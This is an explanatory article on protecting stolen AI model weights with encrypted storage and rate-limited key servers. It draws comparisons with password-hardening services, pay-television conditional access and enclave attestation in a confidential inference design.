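# Rate-limited key release as protection for stolen AI model weights

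## Stolen encrypted weights and what a key server can withhold

Rate-limited key release is a way to protect an AI model after somebody has copied its files. The owner encrypts the files and stores the keys on a separate server, which releases only a limited number of keys per day, and only for requests it approves. A thief who has the files still has to obtain the keys. The daily limit is meant to give the owner time to notice the theft and stop the release of keys before the thief has a working model.

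The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model is little more than a very long list of these numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies them with the user's input. Anyone with the list and enough hardware can run the model.

Most parts of the idea are in everyday use. Password services limit guesses, cloud companies run key servers, and some AI developers cap the data that can leave their networks. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an end-to-end design that rations key releases for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The existing designs are partial, and they limit different things.

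### Why a copy is worth stealing

The standard study of the problem is RAND (2024), for which the US research organisation interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It singled out the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive in developing a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival reproducing either model would also need its training data and algorithmic improvements.

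A thief needs far less, only the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and the computing power to run it. An engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are from 2024 and describe older models, but theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than making one.

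The developer also cannot monitor what the thief does with the stolen copy, close an account to stop its use, or take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The incentive to steal weights may be growing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this argument in its August 2026 risk report, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises. Developers are checking their customers more strictly and making it harder to train an imitation on a model's answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

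### From encrypted file to running model

Encryption at rest means the weights are stored on disk in scrambled form. Without the key, the file looks like random noise. This protects against a stolen drive, a copied backup or a storage folder left open by mistake.

A model cannot run normally while its weights are encrypted. To produce each token, the processors multiply numbers derived from the text by the weights, layer after layer, and using encrypted weights would produce garbage. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for serving a large model. Ordinary inference (running a trained model) therefore begins by decrypting the weights and loading them into the processors' memory. A readable copy of the weights, called the plaintext, exists somewhere as long as the model is in service.

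The data key encrypts the weights. A thief who found it stored next to them could decrypt them, so the owner encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and stores only this encrypted, or wrapped, data key with the weights. The wrapping key normally never leaves the key server, which decides whether to grant each request for a key. Cloud providers sell key servers as key management services.

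To start the model, a machine reads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage. It sends the wrapped key to the key server with a credential, such as an access token, that identifies the requester. The server checks the credential against its rules, unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection. The machine then decrypts the weights, keeps them in memory and uses them to answer users. It does not need to contact the key server again until it restarts.

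Most of the trouble with rationing keys arises because the server takes part in only one exchange, typically for a 32-byte key, and the machine can then use that key to answer millions of questions.

A careful owner keeps the wrapping key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. An intruder who takes over the key server's software can still ask the module to unwrap data keys, but cannot copy the wrapping key. The module does not protect a data key after release, because another machine needs that key to decrypt the weights.

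An enclave, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator is not meant to read, reduces exposure on the machine that receives the key. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running in the enclave, a process called attestation. A key server that requires this statement can release the data key only to a known program on genuine hardware, whereas a plain credential check would release it to anyone holding the right token.

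### What the thief already has

How much the key server can withhold depends on what else the thief took along with the encrypted files.

If the thief took only the encrypted weights, the server can withhold everything needed to decrypt them. Trying every possible 256-bit key is infeasible, and the server will refuse any request without a valid credential, so a rate limit adds almost nothing. The owner can even make the refusal permanent by destroying the wrapping key, provided no other copy survives of either that key or the key that encrypts the weights.

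Such a thief can still wait for the cryptography to fail. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and the agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to decrypt later (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries affect the ciphers that protect stored weights. As a remedy, eight technology companies urged a move to post-quantum standards, which mainly replace the public-key methods that protect data in transit. This suggests that the greater concern is a thief who also recorded the connection over which a data key was sent.

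If a thief has both the ciphertext and a stolen credential that the key server accepts, the thief's requests look legitimate, so the server can't rely on refusal alone. A rate limit then restricts how many keys the thief can get before somebody notices the misuse and cancels the credential.

If a thief has the data key or the plaintext weights, the server has nothing left to withhold. The thief then has offline access, meaning they can run the model without contacting the server again. Changing the wrapping key or re-encrypting the owner's files does not help, because the stolen data key still opens the thief's old copy.

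### Who could get that far

RAND's study rates a developer's security from SL1 to SL5 according to which attackers it could stop. The levels follow five categories of attacker, which RAND describes as thresholds along a continuum. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

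On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that two people familiar with the security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal, who gives the fullest secondary account. Mehta (2026) writes "at or below" in the text of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, but only "below" in the summary. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The difference between these accounts is small compared with the gap between either reading and level 4.

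Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. The objection is a fair reason to distrust the exact rating, but it weakens the main finding less, because Anthropic had already conceded that finding in August. It wrote in its risk report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company's own scaling policy names RAND's level 4 in its security recommendations.

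An intruder that capable is unlikely to stop at stealing the encrypted weights, because the same network contains credentials and running machines, which are more valuable. It would therefore be a mistake to design a key server on the assumption that the thief has only the files.

ai.rud.is lists ten Anthropic security controls from the August report, including two-party approval for access to weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved network locations, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Several of the controls would make a stolen credential less useful or shorten its life, but none, as listed, caps the number of key releases.

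### What a limit can count

A limit of "twenty a day" on a protected model is ambiguous unless the unit is stated. A limit can count key releases, uses of the model, or outgoing bytes, and each of these constrains a different kind of thief.

A limit on key releases caps how often the server hands out a data key, but it doesn't restrict how the key is used afterwards. Ordinarily, one release lets the recipient generate any number of answers for as long as the machine keeps running, or indefinitely if the recipient saves the key.

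Hosted models limit how many prompts or tokens a customer can use per hour. These limits work because the weights stay with the developer and every answer passes through the developer's machines. In an April 2026 incident, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's programming interface, the channel through which software sends prompts to a model. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave them access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out. No weights had leaked, so the contractors could not keep using the models after they lost access. A thief with decrypted weights can run the model without sending requests through the developer's interface, so a limit there has no effect. To limit that thief, each use would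 have to require something new from the key server that the thief cannot save and reuse.

Output caps, which limit how many bytes can leave a network, act earlier, while the files are still inside. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes of storage and noted that this bulk makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. But a cap that would stop a model will not stop a 256-bit data key, which is only 32 bytes long. A cap on the main network also cannot help if the encrypted weights have already left another way, such as in a stolen backup.

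### A thousand keys, twenty a day

A model with one trillion parameters (weights) stored at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. If the owner encrypts all of it under one data key, a rate limit is close to useless. A thief with the ciphertext and a working credential needs only one key release to unlock the whole model permanently, and even a cap of one release a day would allow that.

The natural fix is to divide the weights into 1,000 pieces of 500 megabytes, encrypt each under its own key, and cap the server at 20 key releases a day. The thief then needs 50 days to get all the keys. With these numbers, the scheme appears to work very well, because if the owner spots the misuse after one day and cancels the credential, the thief can decrypt only 20 pieces, or 10 of the 500 gigabytes.

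But the owner also has to load the model, and every machine or group of machines that starts a copy needs the same 1,000 keys. If ten copies restart each day because of crashes, software updates or changing demand, the owner needs 10,000 releases a day. A cap of 20 releases a day would let the owner start only one copy every 50 days, so the cap has to rise to at least 10,000. If the server spreads those releases evenly over the day, a thief who uses the whole allowance can get all 1,000 keys in 2.4 hours. If it enforces only a daily total, the thief can get them as fast as the server can release them.

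Cutting the file into more pieces does not rescue the scheme. Let N be the number of pieces and c the number of complete copies the owner starts per day. The owner needs at least c × N releases a day, so the cap R can be no lower than that. The thief needs N releases, which takes N/R days:

N / R ≤ N / (c × N) = 1 / c

The time a thief needs to collect all the keys depends only on the rate of restarts, not on the number of pieces, N. With a million pieces instead of a thousand, the thief needs a thousand times as many releases, but so does the owner, so the cap has to rise by the same factor.

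| Complete copies the owner starts | Lowest workable cap (releases per day) | Time for a thief who uses the whole cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| One every 50 days | 20 | 50 days |
| 1 a day | 1,000 | 1 day |
| 10 a day | 10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 a day | 100,000 | about 14 minutes |

Setting the cap at exactly what the owner needs helps a little. The thief's 1,000 requests then crowd out 1,000 of the owner's, so one of the ten copies fails to start, and somebody will probably look into it. But few operators would run a service with no slack. If the cap is 11,000, the thief can take the spare 1,000 in a day without causing a failure.

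Separate caps for each credential also slow a thief down. A machine that restarts once a day needs 1,000 releases a day. If its credential is capped at that rate, a thief who steals it needs a day to get all 1,000 pieces, compared with 2.4 hours under the shared cap of 10,000 a day. Short-lived credentials also limit theft. Under the shared cap, a credential that expires after an hour yields about 417 of the 1,000 pieces, if the thief cannot renew it or steal another.

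The owner could also let machines keep their keys through a restart, so they would request keys less often. The cap could then be much lower, but there would be copies of the keys in more places where a thief might find them.

All these measures delay a thief by hours or perhaps days, which helps if the owner has good alarms. But stealing the model requires the same keys, in the same number, as loading it, so counting requests alone cannot distinguish theft from normal use.

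Capping the number of key releases therefore helps only if the server also restricts where the keys go or must contribute to every answer. If the server releases keys only to enclaves on hardware the owner has approved, a thief needs more than a stolen credential. Even ten thousand releases a day to the owner's own machines do not bring the thief closer to the weights, as long as secrets cannot be extracted from that hardware. If every answer instead requires a fresh contribution from the server, the thief continues to need the server indefinitely, and a cap of 20 contributions a day allows only 20 answers a day. This limit is much stronger, but the ordinary way of serving a model cannot provide it, because a machine that has loaded the plaintext weights no longer needs the server.

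## How password services and pay television ration keys

Websites and pay-television companies have rationed keys for years. Websites do it to protect users' passwords, and television companies do it because satellite signals also reach people who have not paid. In both cases the adversary already has the protected data and lacks only a key, much like a thief with a copy of encrypted weights.

### A stolen password file

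A careful website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. At login, the website hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can still hash likely passwords one after another and look for matches. Nobody can count or slow these guesses, because they run on the thief's own hardware.

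Facebook protects its password file with a secret key kept outside it. Its login machines send a hash of the password to a separate server, which transforms the hash with the key and returns the result. The file holds only values derived from that result, so a thief has to send every guess to the server. *Password-Hardened Encryption Revisited* (2025) dates this method to about a decade earlier and adds that single sign-on services have since gathered passwords in fewer places, which makes each theft more damaging.

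Everspaugh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *The Pythia PRF Service*, criticised two features of Facebook's design and built a service called Pythia without them. Facebook's server received the hash, so an intruder there who also learned the account's salt (a random number mixed into the hash) could guess the password offline. Facebook also could not change the server's key for an existing record until that user logged in again. In their talk slides, they give an example of a leak without such a server, in which crackers recovered 90% of 6.5 million ordinary hashes in two weeks.

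### Getting an answer without revealing the guess

Pythia uses a variant of an oblivious pseudorandom function. The function's outputs look random to anyone without the key ("pseudorandom"), and the server holding the key computes them without learning the input ("oblivious").

The calculation takes place in a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied together. In a suitable group it is easy to raise an element to a power and infeasible to work out afterwards which power somebody used. The simplest version has three steps:

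1. The website hashes the typed password x to a group element H(x). It picks a random number r and sends the server the blinded value H(x)^r.
2. The server raises this to its secret key k and returns H(x)^(rk).
3. The website raises the answer to the power 1/r, which cancels r and leaves H(x)^k. It compares this with the value in its file.

An example with small numbers shows how r cancels. Suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, and H(x) is 2, r is 3 and k is 5. The website sends 2^3 = 8. The server computes 8^5, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends that back. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11, so the website can undo r by raising the reply to the fourth power. 16^4 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the same as the remainder of 2^5, the value the website wanted.

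The server received only the 8. Any other password could have produced the same 8 with a different r, so the server gets no information about the guess, however much computing power it has.

A thief with the stolen file has H(x)^k and can compute H of any guess. To test the guess, the thief needs that hash raised to the power k, and only the server knows k. Each new guess requires one request to the server, because the hashes of different passwords have no known relation that would let the thief reuse an earlier answer.

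But this simple version also hides which account the guess is for. The website could name the account when it sends the blinded value, but the server could not check that the two match. An intruder at the website could therefore make a thousand guesses at one person's password and attribute each to a different account.

Pythia closes this gap by blinding the password m and sending the account identifier t in the open. The server hashes t itself and combines it with the blinded password using a pairing, a function e for which e(a, b^r) = e(a, b)^r. The website can still cancel the blinding exponent r, which leaves the output e(H1(t), H2(m))^k, where H1 and H2 are hash functions. A request with the wrong account identifier gets an answer that is useless for the account under attack.

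### Twelve years or a millisecond

Pythia's password service answers at most 10 requests an hour and 300 a month for each account. A 20-bit password is chosen at random from 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities, so it is about as hard to guess as six random digits. Under the hourly limit alone, trying every possibility would take about 12 years. Offline, at an assumed billion guesses a second, it would take about a millisecond.

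| Secret | Offline, a billion guesses a second | 10 guesses an hour | 10 an hour and 300 a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01 milliseconds | 42 days | 2.8 years |
| 20-bit password | 1 millisecond | 12 years | 291 years |
| 40-bit password | 18 minutes | 12.5 million years | 305 million years |
| Random 256-bit key | more than 10^60 years | longer still | longer still |

These are the times needed to try every possibility. On average a thief succeeds halfway through, so Everspaugh and colleagues give 1.4 years for the PIN.

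A deliberately slow hash function helps much less than a server that limits the number of guesses. If each guess takes 0.3 seconds of computing, a single processor core can try every possibility for the 20-bit password in under four days, and a thousand cores need about five minutes. A thief can offset the slow hash by buying more hardware, but more hardware doesn't get more answers out of the server.

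Even with a per-account limit, a thief with a million accounts in the file can make 300 million guesses a month, trying the most common passwords on each account, so the server also needs an alarm on total traffic. The limit also lets anybody who can send requests for an account use up its allowance and lock the owner out.

The last row of the table is the one that applies to the weights' data key.

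### A rate limit on data keys

Pythia helps a website check passwords but leaves the site's other data readable to anyone who takes over its machines. *Simple Password-Hardened Encryption Services* (Lai, Egger and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to release encryption keys, which makes it much more like a key server for weights.

When a user registers, the website makes a data key M, encrypts that user's data with it and deletes M. It keeps two numbers from which M can be recovered only with the password and the help of an outside server, which Lai and colleagues call the rate-limiter:

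T0 = A^x × B^y

T1 = C^x × D^y × M^y

Here x is the rate-limiter's secret key and y is the website's. A and C are hashes of a random number that the rate-limiter chose for this user, while B and D are hashes that depend on the password.

At login, the website computes B^y from the typed password and divides it out of T0. If the password is right, A^x remains. The website sends the result to the rate-limiter, which computes A^x itself and compares the two. If they match, the rate-limiter returns C^x, which the website removes from T1 along with D^y to recover M. If they don't match, the rate-limiter returns a proof that the attempt was wrong and adds it to that user's count of failures. After too many failures, it stops answering requests for that account.

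The prototype handled about 525 requests a second on each processor core, so the extra step is cheap enough for a busy website.

Pythia's server must count every request because it cannot distinguish a right password from a wrong one. The rate-limiter in Lai and colleagues' design can, and it counts only failures. This is an improvement for a website, because a user who logs in forty times a day never reaches the limit, but it also places no limit on a thief who has the right password.

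### Changing the key after a break-in

If somebody steals the password file, Pythia can make the stolen copy useless. The server replaces its key k with a new key k′ and sends the website an update token, the single number k′/k. The website raises every stored value to that power:

(H(x)^k)^(k′/k) = H(x)^k′

No user has to log in or choose a new password. In Everspaugh and colleagues' test, a website updated 100,000 records in under 97 seconds, and they estimate that a million would take under 17 minutes. The thief's copy still depends on k, which the server has erased, so the thief can't test guesses against that copy even with access to the server.

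The token has to stay secret, because a thief who gets it can update the stolen copy too. The change also doesn't protect any password the thief has already guessed. A thief who holds both the old file and the server's old key can still guess passwords offline. *Pivot* (2026) makes the server's key harder to steal by dividing it among several servers.

Lai and colleagues' scheme also lets both parties change their keys. The rate-limiter picks two random numbers, α and β. The website's key becomes αy and the rate-limiter's becomes αx + β. The website then updates its records to match without learning any passwords. The data key M stays the same so that the website does not have to encrypt each user's data again. A thief who recovered M before the change can therefore still decrypt the stolen copy of that user's data.

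### Guarding a guess and guarding a use

These services work because the thief doesn't know the password and has to spend requests finding it. Lai and colleagues put a bound on how far the requests go. Let p1 be the probability of the most common password, p2 that of the second most common, and so on. After Q requests about one account, the chance that a thief in control of the website has learned anything about the hidden data key is at most

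p1 + p2 + … + pQ

plus a negligible amount. For a random 20-bit password, ten requests give a chance of about one in 100,000.

The bound gives no protection against a thief of weights who holds a valid credential. The credential serves as the password, and the thief already knows it, so p1 equals 1. The first request succeeds, and the count of failures stays at zero. Pythia's stricter rule of counting every request would not help either if one data key decrypts the whole model.

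Limiting the rate of requests slows password theft because a thief has to make a very large number of them, almost all of which return nothing useful. But a thief with a valid credential gets a real key from each request, so a limit has to restrict successful requests, which the owner's machines also need to make.

An intruder who has no credential but controls the machine can wait for keys to pass through its memory. On a website with password-hardened encryption, a user's data key passes through memory when that user logs in, so an intruder who stays for a week can collect the keys of everyone who logged in that week. Users who didn't log in remain protected. No part of a model's weights is protected in this way, because every machine that starts the model fetches the keys to all of it, and an intruder on that machine needs to wait only until the next restart.

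Password hardening could still protect the credentials used to reach the key server, which is one route a thief might take. If an engineer's laptop holds an access token encrypted under a passphrase, a thief who copies the disk can guess the passphrase offline, and a weak passphrase is a realistic risk. If decrypting the token also requires a rate-limiter, the thief gets only a few guesses an hour. This doesn't help once the thief has a working token.

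### Keys that last ten seconds

Pay television has to handle successful requests for keys, because its keys go to people who are entitled to them. A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everybody and often has no return channel from the receiver, so a central server can't approve each request. The broadcaster sends the keys in encrypted form along with the programme, and a smart card in the subscriber's receiver, in effect a small key server, decides whether to decrypt them.

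*Functional model of a conditional access system* (EBU Project Group B/CA, 1995), by a working group of European broadcasters, describes how pay television distributes keys. The broadcaster scrambles the picture with a short key called a control word, typically 60 bits long at the time. It encrypts the control word with a service key and broadcasts the result in an entitlement control message. A separate entitlement management message authorises individual cards or groups of cards. The card uses the service key to decrypt the control word and passes it to the chip that unscrambles the picture.

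The control word changed every 2 to 10 seconds in 1995. *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (Roelse, 2013) gives 5 to 10 seconds as typical. At 10 seconds, a channel uses 8,640 control words a day, and sending each one separately to a million subscribers' cards would take 100,000 messages a second. Broadcasters don't have the bandwidth for that, so all the authorised cards share the key that protects the control words.

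Short lifetimes make it pointless to find a control word by trial. Canal Plus's first system in France used a 16-bit control word that stayed valid for a month, so a pirate had to try at most 65,536 values and could then use the right one for weeks. If each control word expires after ten seconds, the pirate has to repeat the search every ten seconds. When a customer stops paying, the broadcaster can leave the customer's card out when it next changes the service key, and the card can't decrypt any control word after that.

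### One card, many viewers

Pirates got around the short lifetimes of control words by card sharing. A paying subscriber connects a genuine card to the internet and sends out each control word as the card decrypts it. Other people receive the scrambled broadcast with their own dishes and use the control words to watch it. *Countermeasures for Attacks on Satellite TV Cards using Open Receivers* (Francis, Sirett and colleagues, 2005) linked the attack to open receivers, programmable boxes that could imitate a broadcaster's own equipment in software.

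Card sharing takes little bandwidth because the control word, the key that decrypts the video, is much smaller than the video itself. Sending 60 bits every ten seconds to each of 10,000 viewers takes about 60 kilobits a second before network overhead, far less than a single digital television channel. Changing the control word every two seconds would raise this to only 300 kilobits a second, so faster key changes hardly hinder a pirate whose card keeps producing the keys.

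Francis and colleagues proposed that the card itself enforce rules of normal use. Such rules might catch a card that serves customers watching dozens of different channels. But if a thousand people watch the same football match, they all need the same control words, so the card decrypts no more of them than it would for one household, and a limit on its requests can't detect the sharing.

Card sharing could be a large business. In 2016, Spanish police arrested 30 people and seized 48,800 decoders and a private plane in an operation against a network that distributed pay television through card sharing and over the internet (Euro Weekly News, 2016).

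Roelse, who worked for the pay-television security company Irdeto, described a way to make shared control words useless in ordinary receivers. The broadcaster sends a random number r instead of the control word, and the card's software encrypts r under a key unique to the receiver's decryption chip. The chip decrypts r and hashes it together with the broadcaster's public key to produce the control word. The chip accepts its unique key only if it comes with the broadcaster's signature. A pirate who knows a control word therefore cannot construct messages that make an unauthorised chip produce it, and has to break into each receiving chip separately or find receivers with unlicensed chips.

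A pirate who extracts the secrets of one authorised chip can still leak control words from it. Roelse proposes tracing the leak to that chip and revoking the chip, which restores security for later broadcasts.

Pirates can also skip the keys and share the picture. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* predicted that this would overtake control-word sharing, and noted that controlling keys can't prevent it, because a legitimate subscriber can do it. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has since described an operation against an illegal streaming network with 22 million users. Markovic (2026) reports in *Police disrupt 57 illegal IPTV services and trace €26 million in crypto* that police from 11 countries disrupted another 57 illegal internet television services in November 2026.

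### Future broadcasts and a fixed file

Changing the control word limits the damage from a leak because the next ten seconds of television need a different key. A pirate who loses access halfway through a match misses the second half. Changing keys doesn't protect stolen model weights in this way, because they are a finished file that a thief needs to decrypt only once.

Recorded films are a better comparison for model weights than live sport. A two-hour film uses 720 control words if each lasts ten seconds. A subscriber can let the card decrypt all 720, record the film and keep it for good. The EBU's working group already listed the sharing of such recordings as piracy in 1995. Dividing the weights into 1,000 pieces with separate keys has the same weakness, because a thief who collects every key keeps a complete copy.

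Replacing keys regularly, as pay television does, can give weights some protection, provided the thief has not yet obtained the data key. Suppose the owner encrypts the weights under a new data key every night and destroys every copy of the old one. A thief who copied Monday's file then has until Monday night to get Monday's key. After that the file is unreadable, even to somebody who later steals a valid credential. At one gigabyte a second, re-encrypting a 500-gigabyte model takes a little over eight minutes, so the added computation is modest. Finding every old backup and every stored copy of the old key is harder.

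*Bi-Homomorphic Lattice-Based PRFs and Unidirectional Updatable Encryption* (2019) points out that the key changes offered by Amazon's and Google's cloud key servers replaced only the wrapping key around the long-term key. Such a change would leave the data key for model weights the same, so a key released on Friday would still open a file stolen on Monday. The paper works on updatable encryption, which lets a storage machine use a token to move data from an old key to a new one without decrypting it. Pythia updates password records in much the same way. Updatable encryption would make nightly key changes safer, since the storage machine would never hold the plaintext weights.

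## Releasing keys only to verified data-centre hardware

Roelse's remedy for card sharing was to tie each television key to one decryption chip. The owner of an AI model can do something similar in a data centre. Before the key server releases the data key, it can require proof that the key is going to an approved program inside an enclave. A thief then can't get the key with a stolen credential alone, because the thief's own computer can't produce the proof.

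*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is a reference design for such a system. The design involves three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the customer who sends prompts, and the cloud provider whose machines run the model. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the machine and the storage holding the encrypted weights, so it also assumes that the encrypted file will be stolen.

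### The key exchange

The owner needs a loader, a program that decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns its answers. Whoever builds the loader also computes its measurement, a hash of the finished program and the software it runs on, so changing the program changes the measurement. The owner adds the expected measurement to the key server's access policy, encrypts the weights with a data key and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.

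The loader itself contains no secrets. Anybody with the program file could take it apart and find a key hidden inside, so the key has to arrive after the enclave has started:

1. Software on the host machine starts the enclave and passes in the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. The enclave has no network connection of its own, and all its traffic goes through one tunnel to the host.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which stays in the enclave.
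3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement and the fresh public key.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key server and sends the attestation and the wrapped data key.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If both are right, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

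The host carries all these messages, and the attacker may control the host. If the public key were sent separately from the attestation, the attacker could substitute their own and receive a data key they could decrypt. The hardware signs the measurement and the public key together, so substituting the key makes the signature invalid.

An attacker could also record an attestation and send it again later. The server would then encrypt the data key to the public key in the old attestation, which is useless without the matching private key. But if the server limits daily releases, repeated messages could use up the limit. The server can prevent this by first sending a random number that the enclave has to include in the attestation. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, has sections on this kind of freshness check and on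 how often a machine should repeat its attestation.

Attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe. If the loader has a bug that lets a specially written prompt read its memory, the weights can leak from an enclave that passes every check. The access policy also has to reject enclaves started in debug mode, because debug mode lets outsiders inspect them.

The owner therefore has to check the loader's source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. An intruder on the build machine could add a few lines that leak the weights, and the owner would then approve the measurement of the altered program. The most direct defence is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and should get identical files. If the build can't be made reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the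 program with its source, or using a version that a third party has built and checked.

### Reaching the accelerators

Accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, do most of a large model's arithmetic. The decrypted weights have to reach them without passing through memory that the host can read.

Some accelerators have their own enclave features, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic give Nvidia's H100 as an example. In the tightest arrangement, the accelerator produces its own attestation and receives the data key directly. The main processor only forwards encrypted data, so it needs no enclave. Alternatively, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. This requires two enclaves, and a flaw in either could expose the weights.

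If the accelerator lacks these features, or the owner doesn't use them, the owner can attach it to the main processor's enclave and use hardware controls to block every other program on the machine from reaching it. It is simpler to treat an entire virtual machine as the enclave, with the accelerator inside it, but then a flaw anywhere in that machine's operating system could expose the weights. In both cases the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight".

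Anthropic was working on a system of this second kind, described in its companion post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. A small loader runs on its own virtual machine and looks to the rest of the software like an accelerator. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the protected zone, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection.

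This version leaves a large gap because the owner of the weights still has to trust the machine's operator, which an enclave is supposed to make unnecessary. The technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

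The reference design also does not cover the connections between accelerators. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights needs at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a real system would have to protect those connections.

### Who controls the key server

This protection depends on the server that checks the attestation. Anyone who can change the server's rules or use its wrapping key doesn't need to attack the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the server.

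The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own key service, in the owner's account, because some of these services can already check attestations from the provider's enclaves. But an attacker who took over an administrator's account at a developer that uses Amazon's cloud could find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and look up which wrapping key protects them. They could then edit the key's access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and decrypt the weights.

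Even a perfectly working enclave wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker bypasses it. A rate limit wouldn't stop it either, because one data key can decrypt the whole model, and an administrator who can edit the access policy can probably raise the limit too.

The owner can make such edits harder. At SL4, RAND asks for at least 24 hours between proposing and adopting any change to the code that people and programs use to access the weights. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. Applying the same delay to changes to the key server's policy would give the owner a day to notice an edit, provided the administrator's account can't switch the delay off.

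The provider faces no such delay, because it runs the key service and has physical and network access to it. This matters to Anthropic, which offers Claude directly and, according to its February 2026 risk report, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon designed its Nitro system to keep its own operators out. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim, but few customers could check it themselves.

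The second place to keep the wrapping key is a machine that the developer owns, possibly in another cloud or in its own building. Then neither the cloud provider nor an intruder in the cloud account controls the key. The developer has to write or adapt the key server, protect its keys and connect it to the enclaves over an outside network. The server also has to check attestations correctly, which is easy to get wrong. If it accepts an attestation with an invalid signature, it will send the data key to an attacker's program.

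Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this placement eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong. The placement stops an attacker from doing so through the cloud account, but the developer's own server also has rules, which somebody is authorised to change.

The third place for the wrapping key is inside the enclave, next to the loader. The enclave generates the key and never lets it out, so no administrator can use it directly. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key can be lost when they stop. One workaround is to keep an enclave running at all times, with the key in its encrypted memory. If that enclave crashes and no other has the key, the owner can no longer decrypt the weights it protects.

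| Place of the key server | Who could decrypt a copy of the encrypted weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | The provider, anyone who can edit the access policy, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Trusting the provider and every administrator |
| Developer's own machine | Anyone who administers that machine or breaks into it | Building the server and checking attestations correctly |
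| Inside the enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave or gets altered code approved | Keeping the key when the enclave stops |

### A log, and a server that is usually offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the server to decrypt the weights, wherever the server sits. With one data key for the model, this log is short enough that a person could check it every morning. If ten enclaves start in a day, the log should have ten entries, each matching a start that the owner's staff or scheduling software ordered. An eleventh entry means somebody has a key they shouldn't have, or the records are wrong.

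The log has to be kept where an intruder can't tamper with it. RAND asks for monitoring logs at SL4 that the hardware makes impossible to edit, for instance by sending them over a one-way connection to a separate network. A log kept by the cloud provider is weaker evidence against the provider itself, because an operator who can bypass the access policy may also be able to bypass the log. The log also records only key releases, not what a thief does with a key afterwards.

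For especially risky models with few users, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest "controlled availability", in which the owner keeps the key server offline except when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. An attacker with a stolen credential then usually can't reach the server.

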